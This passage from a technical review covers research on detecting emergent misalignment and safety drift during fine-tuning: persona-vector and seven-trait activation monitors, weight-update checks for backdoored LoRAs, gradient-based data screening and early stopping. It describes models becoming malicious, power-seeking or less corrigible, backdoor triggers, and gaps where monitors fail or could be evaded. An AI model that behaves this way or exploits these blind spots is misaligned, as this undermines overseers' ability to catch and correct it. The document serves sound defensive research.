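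The method assumes that a vector taken from the original model keeps its meaning as the weights change. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some support for this. It extracted vectors at successive points in the pretraining of two open models and found that even early vectors could generally steer the finished chat models, which had since undergone far more training than a typical fine-tuning run involves. "Evil" was a partial exception, since vectors for it from before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect in one of the models, Apertus-8B. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard recipe produces no usable vector for some traits, though a vector borrowed from a related fine-tuned model can work instead.

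Chen and colleagues also used persona vectors to predict a shift before training. They ran the training examples through the original model and compared its activations on the dataset's answers with its activations on the answers it would have written itself. If the dataset's answers lie further along the "evil" vector, training on them should push the model in that direction. The comparison matters because some questions produce high readings whatever the answer.

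Wang and colleagues tested a related way of screening data. They turned up latent 10, the toxic persona latent, in the original GPT-4o and measured the training loss on each dataset. The loss fell on every dataset of incorrect advice and rose on almost every dataset of correct advice, so the toxic persona makes bad advice easier to predict. As a classifier of bad advice, the change in loss scored 0.82 on single examples and 0.91 when averaged over 6,000 examples, on a scale where 1 is perfect. That is accurate enough to pick out datasets for closer review, but not to decide which individual examples to delete. The test also used synthetic advice that was deliberately wrong, which should be easier to recognise than the occasional errors in a real dataset.

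### Adding the vector during training

A persona vector can also be used to prevent the change it measures. In preventative steering, the trainer adds a multiple of the vector to the activations throughout fine-tuning:

x′ = x + c·v

and removes it when training ends. It may seem odd to push a model towards evil in order to keep it good. But if the added vector already makes the bad answers likely, training has less reason to change the weights to produce them. Once the vector is gone, the weights that remain should have acquired less of the trait.

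Steering the other way during training can make misalignment worse. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that steering a model away from the persona direction during fine-tuning raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas equally strong steering in a random direction lowered it. This result comes from a single experimental condition, but it fits the same explanation, that the weights learn to compensate for the steering and the compensation remains when the steering stops.

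Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved models' scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested its effect on refusals. They fine-tuned three open models on data that teaches sycophancy or hallucination, and raised the steering strength c from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. Without steering, trait levels were 89–100% in the fine-tuned models, compared with 4–34% in the originals. The table shows the trait level at c = 3, and the share of harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard set of attacks, that succeeded at c = 0 and c = 3.

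| Model | Trait in the training data | Trait level at c = 3 | Successful attacks, c = 0 → c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophancy | 27.9% | 8.2% → 11.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Hallucination | 94.6% | 61.0% → 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Sycophancy | 59.8% | 20% → 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Hallucination | 77.3% | 72.3% → 4.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Sycophancy | 76.4% | 48% → 48% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Hallucination | 70.0% | 91.2% → 6.3% |

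Steering only partly prevented the traits, and it hardly prevented hallucination in Llama at all. Tang and colleagues steered a single layer in each model, so steering more layers might work better. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points within any series, so the method did little harm to general ability.

The effect on refusals was larger and harder to predict. Training on the hallucination data had badly weakened refusals, and steering restored many of them, although the vector was not designed to do this. On the unsafe prompts of XSTest, however, Qwen2.5-14B still complied with 37–43% no matter how strong the steering was. For sycophancy, the same model's compliance on XSTest rose with steering from 42% to 59%, while its HarmBench result stayed level. Each figure comes from one training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the 39- to 85-point drops in compliance for hallucination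 are too large for that. Anyone who uses preventative steering should therefore measure refusals on more than one test afterwards, even if the trait and the MMLU score both look fine.

### Seven traits and a regressor

Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland built a monitor that tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

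For each trait they wrote five system prompts that encourage it and five that discourage it. One of the harmlessness prompts, for example, tells the model to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite tells the model to help regardless. They combined every prompt with 30 ordinary questions, which gives 150 activations on each side, and recorded the activation at the last token before the model would begin its answer. The trait's direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

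dₜ = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

They did this once for each model, before any fine-tuning. During the run they fed 115 neutral prompts to the model every 10 training steps. These cover technical, ethical, emotional and casual topics, plus a few that press the model to agree, and none mentions the traits. The drift along trait t at checkpoint k is

driftₜ = (h̄ₖ · dₜ − h̄₀ · dₜ) / ‖h̄₀‖

where h̄ₖ is the average activation over the 115 prompts. Dividing by the length of the starting activation puts different models on a comparable scale. Suppose the average activation has length 20 before training, and its component along harmlessness falls from 3.0 to 1.0. The drift is then (1.0 − 3.0)/20 = −0.10. Seven such numbers make up the drift vector.

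The last step, turning the seven numbers into an alarm, requires labelled examples. For each of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the team did 12 LoRA runs on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful compliance, and harmless school mathematics. They measured the misalignment rate at each run's 13 checkpoints, using 72 of Betley's questions. They then fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict that rate from the drift vector. A checkpoint counts as dangerous when its measured rate exceeds 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm when the predicted rate is above the same threshold.

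Most of the effort goes into this calibration. For one model, it involves 156 checkpoints and 11,232 answers for GPT-4o to judge. It also requires deliberately training misaligned models. After that, checking each new checkpoint only requires running 115 prompts through it, without generating or judging any answers.

The team tested the monitor on 36 runs that used three datasets held out from calibration: risky financial advice, subtle misinformation, and number sequences with sinister associations. The runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 dangerous and 251 safe.

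- The monitor missed 4 dangerous checkpoints: a false negative rate of 4/217, or 1.8%.
- It flagged 5 safe ones: a false positive rate of 5/251, or 2.0%.
- It therefore classified 459 of 468 correctly, or 98.1%.

Nearly half of these checkpoints were dangerous, a share that would be rare in practice. If only one in 100 were dangerous, the same detection and false-alarm rates would give about 98 true alarms and 197 false ones in every 10,000 checkpoints. That estimate may overstate the problem of false alarms, because all five in the test occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none occurred in the 12 runs that stayed safe throughout. But all 12 used the number sequences, so the test gives little evidence about how often the monitor would go off on the varied harmless data that customers bring.

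### How much the seven traits add

Nghiem and colleagues tested simpler signals on the same task. The table includes ridge regression, which uses a weighted sum of the inputs, and gradient boosting, another method that combines decision trees.

| Signal | Regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | Random forest | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Seven traits | Gradient boosting | 2.3% | 11.6% |
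| Seven traits | Ridge | 16.6% | 21.1% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Ridge | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| "Evil" persona vector | Random forest | 14.7% | 8.4% |
| Main axis of trait drift | Random forest | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Seven main components of the raw activation shift | Ridge | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the activation shift | Random forest | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Sparse autoencoder with 256 latents | Ridge | 31.8% | 19.9% |
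| Size of the LoRA update in each layer | Ridge | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Training loss | Random forest | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss, which customers of a fine-tuning service already see, missed almost half of the dangerous checkpoints. This is expected, because the loss measures only how well the model does on the training task.

The "evil" persona vector missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged 64 of the 251 safe ones. Part of the seven-trait monitor's advantage over it comes from the random forest. With ridge regression, the seven traits did no better overall than the single vector and missed more dangerous checkpoints. Gradient boosting would have flagged 11.6% of safe checkpoints, compared with 2.0% for the random forest, and the calibration data alone gave little reason to prefer the random forest. A developer who repeats the procedure should probably expect a false positive rate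 between the two.

The sparse autoencoder in this comparison is also a poor stand-in for OpenAI's. It had 256 latents and took seconds to train, so its result is not evidence against the toxic persona latent.

The choice of traits matters. The same random forest missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints when it used seven directions for unrelated qualities, such as formality and humour, and 43.9% when it used seven random directions. But three of the original seven traits, honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility, were enough to give the same four misses and five false alarms as the full set.

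Most drift follows a single axis, along which a model becomes less harmless, less helpful and more power-seeking. This axis accounts for 78.6% of the variation between the calibration runs, but a model's position on it is not enough to predict the misalignment rate. Two of the Llama runs ended at nearly the same point, yet the one trained on insecure code had a misalignment rate of 4.0% and the one trained on subtle misinformation had a rate of 29.2%. Their profiles across the seven traits differed, and the random forest can use that difference.

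A more serious concern is that the test datasets may not have been very new. Two of the three consist of harmful professional advice, like the bad medical advice in the calibration set. When the team left the medical advice out of calibration and tested on it, the monitor missed 85% of dangerous checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. In another experiment, they removed all harmful advice from calibration but added a dataset that glorifies reckless sports, and the monitor missed only 7.6% of the dangerous advice checkpoints. Without the sports data, it missed 68.0%, and the calibration set for two of the models contained no dangerous checkpoints. The monitor can evidently detect a new kind of bad data if its calibration included enough dangerous checkpoints of some kind.

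### Harmless and dangerous answers to the same prompts

Any fine-tuning changes a model's activations, so a monitor might be detecting only that training has happened. Nghiem and colleagues tested this with the reckless-sports data, which they had kept out of the original calibration. They paired each dangerous answer with a safety-conscious answer to the same prompt, written by GPT-4o. They then trained each of the four models three times on 1,000 dangerous answers and three times on the 1,000 matching safe answers, for 24 runs in all.

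Training on the dangerous answers led to average misalignment rates between 7.4% and 26.4%, depending on the model, while training on the safe answers led to rates below 0.5%. Llama still drifted 72% as far on safe answers as on dangerous ones, but the monitor predicted a misalignment rate only 21% as high. For Qwen, the figures were 65% and 39%. In total, the monitor missed 6 of 96 dangerous checkpoints (6.2%) and flagged 2 of 216 safe ones (0.9%).

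This is the best evidence that the monitor responds to what the model is learning, not just to how much it has changed. It also covers a second kind of harmless data, which the main test lacked. But the results were uneven. Qwen had only eight dangerous checkpoints, all close to the 6% line, and the monitor missed four of them.

### Early warning, or a cheaper test?

An early alarm would let a trainer stop a run before any harm was done. In Nghiem's main test, 24 runs became dangerous. In four of them, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6%. It came at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterwards in four. The median lead time was zero steps and the mean was 0.4. The longest average lead was 10 steps, or one checkpoint, for Llama trained on risky financial advice.

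This is compatible with Wang's finding that the toxic persona latent rises while the misalignment rate is still zero, because the two experiments measured different things. Wang and colleagues varied the amount of bad data and looked at finished models. Nghiem and colleagues followed single runs on datasets of mostly bad examples, in which behaviour changed within a few dozen steps. A latent could easily detect a small amount of bad data in a finished model and still give no warning before behaviour changes in a run on mostly bad data.

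The trait monitor's design also makes early alarms less likely. Its random forest learned to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, so a perfect one would raise the alarm exactly when the rate crossed the threshold. A monitor trained to predict the rate 20 or 50 steps later might give earlier warning, if the activations contain that information. The timing is also imprecise, because checkpoints are 10 steps apart and each has only 72 answers. Four misaligned answers give a rate of 5.6% and five give 6.9%, so a single answer can decide when a run counts as dangerous.

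For now, the trait monitor is better understood as a low-compute substitute for frequent testing. A trainer who has the resources for only one full behavioural test could check activations every 10 steps and run the test when the monitor detects a change, instead of waiting until the end of the run. If the test confirms the damage, the trainer can return to the last good checkpoint instead of discarding the run. Wang's reward-hacking model suggests a different benefit, which is that activations may reveal problems that the standard questions would never detect.

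### When the training setup changes

A calibrated monitor is tied to the conditions of its calibration, and Nghiem and colleagues measured what happens when these change.

Switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, raised the two tree-based regressors' miss rates to between 21.5% and 21.7%. Models drifted in nearly the same direction under both methods, but drift that took about 60 steps with LoRA took at most 10 with full fine-tuning. The random forest consistently predicted rates that were too low. Lowering its alarm threshold from 6% to 3.5% would have cut its miss rate to 8.9%, but the team found that threshold by looking at the test results, which a trainer could not do in advance.

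A monitor that tracks only a persona vector may fail under full fine-tuning at any threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that when researchers trained a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code, LoRA moved its activations along the persona direction. The movement aligned less with that direction as they raised the LoRA rank, and under full fine-tuning on the same data it pointed slightly or strongly the other way. Nghiem found a closer match between the two methods, but in smaller models trained on advice data, and it is not yet clear which of these differences matters.

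Applying the monitor to a model it wasn't calibrated on is even riskier. The team pooled the calibration data from their four smaller models and tested the result on two models with 14 billion weights. On Phi-4, it missed no dangerous checkpoints and flagged 7.4% of safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, although the calibration data included a smaller model from the same family. Ridge regression missed 34.5%. After calibration on Qwen 14B's own runs, the random forest missed 16.4%. A user couldn't have told from the monitor's output that it worked on Phi-4 but failed on Qwen, because a monitor that never raises an alarm gives the same output on a dangerous run as on a safe one.

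Longer training causes false alarms. Over 626 steps on the harmless Alpaca data, models drifted so far that an alarm using only the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The team fixed this by adding a long harmless run to the calibration data and giving the regressor the number of steps completed as an input. The revised alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on risky financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the harmless checkpoints. It worked best with the main axis alone; with all seven traits, it flagged 95% of Llama's harmless checkpoints.

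They found no such fix for a model that is already misaligned when fine-tuning begins. The original monitor raised no alarms in this case because it measures drift from the starting point. A misaligned starting model has zero drift by definition, and further training may move it very little. After recalibration on misaligned starting models, the monitor flagged every checkpoint when the threshold between safe and dangerous was set at 15% or lower. It became somewhat selective only at a threshold of 22%, where it missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones. A developer who fine-tunes a model downloaded from a stranger therefore needs to test its behaviour before training starts.

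The monitor may also miss conditional misalignment, in which a model misbehaves only when it sees cues from its training data. Neither the 115 prompts nor the questions behind the calibration labels contain such cues, so the model could look safe on both. Nghiem and colleagues did not test hidden triggers of this kind. They also did not calibrate the monitor on refusal rates, so a developer worried about safety drift would have to fit a new regressor to different labels.

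## Monitors that use weights, gradients and successive checkpoints

An activation monitor can miss behaviour that the developer's prompts don't bring out. A developer can also subtract the weights before training from the weights after it and examine the difference without running the model on any prompts. Gradients link harmful changes to particular training examples, and tests on successive checkpoints show when the model's behaviour changes.

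### Comparing the update with a known direction

A simple check is whether the weights are moving the same way as in a model that someone has deliberately misaligned. If Δ is the update and v is the known direction, each written out as one long list of numbers, their cosine similarity is

cos(Δ, v) = ⟨Δ, v⟩ / (‖Δ‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity between Δ and v is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths. For Δ = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), it is 3/5, or 0.6.

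Constanza Fierro and Fabien Roger proposed this check in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025). *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) calls it a promising way to detect emergent misalignment during training without testing behaviour, but notes that the evidence comes only from models with 7 billion weights.

The check assumes that different kinds of bad data change the weights in similar ways. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) provides some support for this. It found that setting weights involved in misalignment from one narrow dataset to zero before fine-tuning on another often reduced the emergent misalignment that followed. However, two datasets can change the same weights in different directions.

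For safety drift, the nearest equivalent is movement along the danger direction in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. Across three models and two harmless datasets, Wang and colleagues found that this movement increased throughout training while safety scores fell. Both changes were larger with more data. Qwen3-8B moved about 8 units and ended with a safety score of 3.8 after training on 3,000 Alpaca examples, compared with 12 units and −0.3 after 50,000. This measure is not yet a monitor, because Wang and colleagues set no alarm threshold and their results don't show how far a run can move and stay safe, since safety fell in all six combinations of model and dataset.

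Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to distrust a check made only at the start. For small updates, they approximate the loss of safety as

½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F, the Fisher information matrix, measures how sharply the model's answers to safety prompts change as the weights move in each direction. Only a few directions are steep. The first steps of training on an unrelated task may avoid them, but the curvature of the task's own loss can then bend the path towards them. Under the paper's assumptions, movement along the steep directions grows at least as fast as t², where t is training time. The damage depends on the square of that movement, so it grows at least as fast as t⁴, and doubling the training time would multiply it by 16.

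The theorem covers only early training and assumes, for simplicity, that the starting model is already optimal on safety. It also doesn't closely match Wang's measurements, in which movement along the danger direction was fastest at the start. That direction may not be one of the steep ones, however, and both results suggest checking the accumulated update throughout a run instead of relying on the first gradient.

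### Reading the update without a reference

A developer may not know what kind of damage to look for. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, let the update itself supply the directions. They break the change in each weight matrix into simple components, using the singular value decomposition:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The components are ordered by size, so u₁ is the output direction that fine-tuning changed most, u₂ is the next, and so on. Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 directions from each of two matrices per layer, for 40 per layer. They run ordinary conversations through the tuned model and record the lowest and highest cosine similarity between its activations and each direction. The monitor flags any later input whose similarities fall outside these ranges.

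With t directions and n ordinary conversations, the chance that the next ordinary conversation triggers a false alarm is at most about 2t/n, because a new value is equally likely to hold any rank among those seen so far. With 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations, the limit would be 4%. The measured rates were lower.

The main tests used models with backdoors, which complied with harmful requests only when a trigger phrase appeared. Other tests used models trained to "unlearn" a topic, and the monitor had to flag questions about that topic.

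| Models tested | Flagged from the prompt | Flagged by the end of the answer | False positives on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA backdoors, four trigger types | 97.0–100% | 100% | 0.2–0.4% |
| LoRA backdoor, fifth trigger type | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.2% |
| Full fine-tuning backdoors | 93.1–100% | 93.3–100% | 0.6% |
| Reinforcement-learning backdoors | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.7% |
| Unlearned topics | 34.2–89.2% | 36.2–95.4% | 0.7–1.8% |

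Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the weak result to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which were already common in the ordinary conversations. When they repeated the training with unusual trigger words, the monitor still flagged only 52.5% of prompts and 69.7% of completed answers.

The directions appeared in the weights before the backdoors were fully working. In the full fine-tuning runs, the backdoors were fully working at around step 250, but at step 100 the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt for two of the three trigger types. For the third, it flagged 84% in one model and 71% in another. A developer would find this early signal hard to use because, unlike the researchers, they wouldn't know which triggers to include in the test prompts.

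The paper does not test its method on emergent misalignment, and the method seems poorly suited to detecting it. A model that has become broadly malicious would behave that way in the ordinary conversations too, so the monitor would record the misbehaviour as normal. The method also requires the original model's weights, and an attacker could evade it by reordering the tuned model's internal dimensions.

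Another approach uses only summary statistics of the update. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, wanted to screen LoRA files that strangers share online. For each of four attention matrices in one layer, they compute the update's largest singular value, its overall size, how sharply its entries peak, and two measures of concentration:

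E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

H = −Σⱼ πⱼ log πⱼ, where πⱼ is σⱼ's share of the total

Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8 and H = 0.64, while three equal values give E = 0.33 and H = 1.10. A backdoor often links one trigger to one response, so its update should be more concentrated than an ordinary fine-tuning update.

For each of three small models, researchers fitted a classifier to 400 harmless LoRAs and 100 with backdoors, then tested it on 50 new ones of each kind. The classifiers made no mistakes, but each was tested on only 50 backdoored LoRAs, so its true miss rate could still be as high as about 6%. The test LoRAs also had the same two trigger types as the ones used to fit the classifiers, and the test assumed an attacker who did not try to evade detection.

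*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation on another small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using only the size of the update. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found size to be the least informative statistic, so a rule that works for one set of backdoors may fail for another.

### Tracing damage to training examples

None of these checks identifies the training examples that caused the damage, so researchers compare gradients to find them. An example's gradient shows how training on it would change the weights, so two examples with similar gradients change the model in similar ways even if their text has nothing in common. Persona vectors can also rank training data, but they measure how the model represents the answers rather than how training on them would change it.

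A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has trainable weights, which is too many to store for every example. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, introduced a compressed version called SimpleLoRIF. It multiplies each weight matrix's gradient by fixed random matrices to shrink it to 32 rows and 32 columns, and keeps only the largest component, uvᵀ. This leaves 64 numbers per matrix. The similarity between examples x and y is then

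s(x, y) = Σ (uₓ·u_y)(vₓ·v_y)

with the sum running over the chosen matrices. SimpleLoRIF uses only the last four transformer blocks (the repeated units that make up the model), so the gradient calculation can stop before it reaches the rest. In a test on mathematics data, this cut the time by about 92%. Two blocks gave noticeably worse results, and six or eight were hardly better than four. The team processed all 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, in about an hour on eight H100 chips.

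Reddy and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment using two models already fine-tuned on insecure code. They collected clearly misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, then scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 matching secure code examples by how closely their gradients resembled those of the misaligned answers. The AUROC, the chance that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one, was 0.865 for Mistral and 0.604 for Qwen, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

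Before the insecure-code training, the models' figures were only 0.431 and 0.552. The method can therefore help explain the damage afterwards, but these results give little reason to expect it would have screened out the insecure code beforehand. Its performance also depends on the model. When the tuned Qwen model processed Mistral's misaligned answers, the AUROC fell to 0.247, meaning the method usually scored the secure code as more suspicious than the insecure code.

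Screening worked better for ordinary safety drift. The team used a small model, Qwen3 0.6B, to compare the gradients of Tulu 3 examples with those of 43,469 unsafe answers, and removed the 20% of examples that were most similar. They then trained four larger models on the rest. The table shows the success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to harmful requests.

| Model | All data | 20% removed at random | 20% removed by a safety judge | 20% removed by gradient |
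|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The paper's headline drop of up to 22% is a relative reduction, which for Qwen was a fall of 10.7 percentage points. Against a different attack, which works up to the harmful request gradually over a conversation, the filter reduced the success rate by 3.0 to 6.7 percentage points. Scores on tests of general ability, mathematics, code and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on the unfiltered data.

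Removing more data isn't always better. For Llama 3.2 1B, the attack success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the share of data removed increased to 20%, but it rose to 39.0% when 40% was removed. The filter may be discarding useful safety training data. It removed 39% of a subset built around jailbreak prompts, and the removed examples include a plain refusal of an illegal request. Developers who use this kind of filter should probably exempt refusals, though the team did not test that.

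### A risk score for each example

Wang and colleagues score each example against their danger and safety directions instead of a collection of unsafe answers. For example z, let ΔWₘ(z) be the change that one training step on z would make to weight matrix m. The score is

risk(z) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWₘ(z)/‖ΔWₘ(z)‖, v̂_danger,ₘ − v̂_safety,ₘ⟩

Dividing by the size of the change prevents short answers, which tend to produce large gradients, from dominating the ranking.

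To test the score, they ranked each dataset by risk, took five groups of 1,000 examples from the top of the ranking to the bottom, and trained a separate model on each. These are the shares of harmful requests that succeeded after training on groups from Dolly:

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
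| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

Every group contained the same number of ordinary, harmless-looking examples, so the choice of data alone accounted for Qwen's failure rate ranging from 2.6% to 71.3%. Across two datasets, three models and two versions of the danger direction, the score ranked the five groups correctly in 10 of 12 tests. Five competing scores were correct in only 2 of 30 tests. Rankings from one model also applied to others. Scores computed with Qwen3-8B correctly ranked the groups for the 32-billion-weight version, where failure rates ranged from 28.9% down to 2.0%.

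The score depends heavily on the weights at which the developer computes the gradients. Wang and colleagues look for weights where a small change sharply affects safety, including checkpoints partway through a fine-tuning run. When they computed the gradients at a less sensitive point, training on Qwen's highest-risk group produced a failure rate of 38.4% instead of 71.3%. This agrees with Reddy's insecure-code result and Springer's theory, in which gradients at the starting weights can also fail to reveal what happens later.

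### Stopping before misalignment appears

A trainer could stop the run early instead of removing examples, ending it after the model has learned the task but before it starts to misbehave. Schreiber and Goldstein tested whether such a point exists. They fine-tuned 12 open models, with between 4 billion and 671 billion weights, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and compared each with a counterpart trained on secure code. They gave both versions 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about how to respond to a betrayal, and had a judge score the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A run counted as misaligned if the insecure version scored significantly lower than the secure one.

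Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three more became misaligned in one run. GPT-4o also became misaligned, but only 7.5% of its answers to the usual eight questions were misaligned, compared with 20% in Betley's experiment. Larger models were generally more susceptible, but with 13 models and only a few very large ones, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of model family.

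For the seven misaligned runs on open models, Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint that did not differ significantly from the secure-code version, then measured how well the model had learned its task, writing insecure code, by that point. A high figure means that the model learned to write insecure code before it became broadly misaligned.

| Model | Run | Last safe step, out of 40 | Task learned |
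|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2 | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 2 | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1 | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 2 | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 2 | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 2 | 28 | 87.2% |

The average is 93%. Stopping lost the most task performance in the second Qwen3-235B run (a quarter) and the Llama run (an eighth). The safe step for Qwen3-235B moved from 24 to 12 when only the random seed changed, so a trainer can't work out a stopping point once and reuse it.

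The 93% is probably optimistic. Schreiber and Goldstein chose each stopping point after seeing the whole run, and compared the resulting model with one trained on matching safe data, which a company fine-tuning on its own documents wouldn't have. A real difference can also be too small to be statistically significant.

Bad medical advice was much harder to separate from misalignment. Training on it made all 12 models misaligned, and none had a safe checkpoint later than step 4. In the 11 models that had a safe checkpoint, training had achieved on average only 38.6% of its eventual reduction in loss by then, and none had reached 90%. The test itself may be part of the reason, since a model that has learned to give reckless medical advice will naturally do badly on questions about harm and human welfare. The result is also consistent with the Maryland group's finding of emergent misalignment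 in models with only 7 to 9 billion weights, trained mainly on bad advice.

Early stopping doesn't always remove the underlying tendency. When Schreiber and Goldstein used system prompts that encouraged bad behaviour, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure-code version. Early stopping worked better in DeepSeek-V3.1. Under an "evil" prompt, the early-stopped model gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for the fully trained version and 36% for the secure-code version.

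A customer of a fine-tuning service may have no checkpoint from the middle of a run, so for GPT-4o, Schreiber and Goldstein reduced the learning rate to 3% of the default instead. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%, from 2.38 points to 0.56. They tested only one reduced learning rate on one model.

### Does hallucination come first?

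If a milder fault reliably appeared before malicious behaviour, a trainer could use it as a warning. Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) looked for such a fault in *Tracking the Emergence and Evolution of Misaligned Traits* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on correct, mildly wrong and strongly wrong versions of medical and mathematics data. They saved a checkpoint every two steps and had GPT-4.1-mini score each checkpoint's answers for hallucination and for "evil", defined as an active wish to harm or manipulate.

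On wrong medical data, hallucination rose sharply from step 2, while malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16. By step 20, the "evil" score had reached 31 out of 100 for the mild version and 47 for the strong one. The study's abstract gives hallucination a lead of 18 to 22 checkpoints over malicious answers, which would be 36 to 44 steps, but the reported onsets imply a lead of only about six or seven checkpoints.

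On wrong mathematics data, hallucination also rose, to above 60, but malicious behaviour stayed close to zero. An alarm based on hallucination would therefore have correctly signalled malicious behaviour in the medical runs but given false alarms in the mathematics runs. The early rise in hallucination may also show only that the model is learning its training data, since training on false statements directly teaches a model to make them.

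Schreiber and Goldstein's results don't show a consistent order either. They tested checkpoints on TruthfulQA, a related but different measure that uses questions that invite common misconceptions. Alignment fell first in three of the five insecure-code runs where both truthfulness and alignment fell, and truthfulness fell first in one. In the remaining run, both had the same last safe checkpoint. A rise in hallucination is a good reason to run a full misalignment test, but it isn't enough to justify stopping a run.

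### After an alarm

Stopping the run prevents further damage but doesn't undo the damage already done. In the Maryland group's tests, the alarm usually went off as the misalignment rate crossed the danger threshold, so a trainer would normally also have to return to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein found support for this in their experiments, but they chose the checkpoints by testing behaviour after the run had finished. None of these studies used an automatic alarm to trigger a rollback and then tested the resulting model.

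Removing the data responsible means retraining from the original weights on the remaining data. Reddy and Wang both trained new models on selected data and found them safer, but they selected the data before training, without waiting for an alarm. Neither tried to repair a damaged checkpoint by training it further on cleaner data. The damaged checkpoint is still worth keeping until the trainer has used it to look for the harmful examples, because Reddy could identify the insecure code from gradients only after the model had become misaligned.

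Only the GPT-4o experiment directly tested a lower learning rate against emergent misalignment, and it used the lower rate from the start of training. We don't know whether lowering the rate halfway through a run would help. None of these measures is likely to be enough when the task itself teaches the misbehaviour, as with the reckless medical advice, because with an earlier checkpoint or a lower learning rate, the model would avoid the harm mainly by learning less of the task.

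## Audits of finished models and reports from developers

People who buy or download a fine-tuned model usually can't watch its training, but they can question the finished model and compare its answers with those of the model it came from, if that model is available. This kind of audit needs no access to weights or training data, so it can cover models that people already rely on. However, the result depends heavily on which questions the auditor asks, and partly on luck.

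### Models already in use

Khan, Winecoff and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, audited 100 models. Some were widely used medical and legal fine-tunes, and others were fine-tunes of open models that the researchers could compare with the originals under controlled conditions. A clinic might install one of the widely used medical models, but the model's developers may have changed the data, training method and settings together, so an auditor can't tell which change affected a score. The auditor knows what changed in a controlled fine-tune, but nobody relies on the resulting model.

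The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US policy group, published *Out of Tune*, a study by Khan and colleagues of fine-tuned models that nobody had trained to be less safe. The models' measured safety still changed a great deal. They frequently improved on some safety benchmarks and got worse on others, so an auditor who ran only one benchmark could call the same model safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark. Khan and colleagues conclude that a safety test of the original model is a poor basis for approving its fine-tunes. A 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, *The Fine-Tune That Erased the Alignment You Inherited*, summarises the study's point that drift can appear in long, task-specific conversations that single-question benchmarks do not cover.

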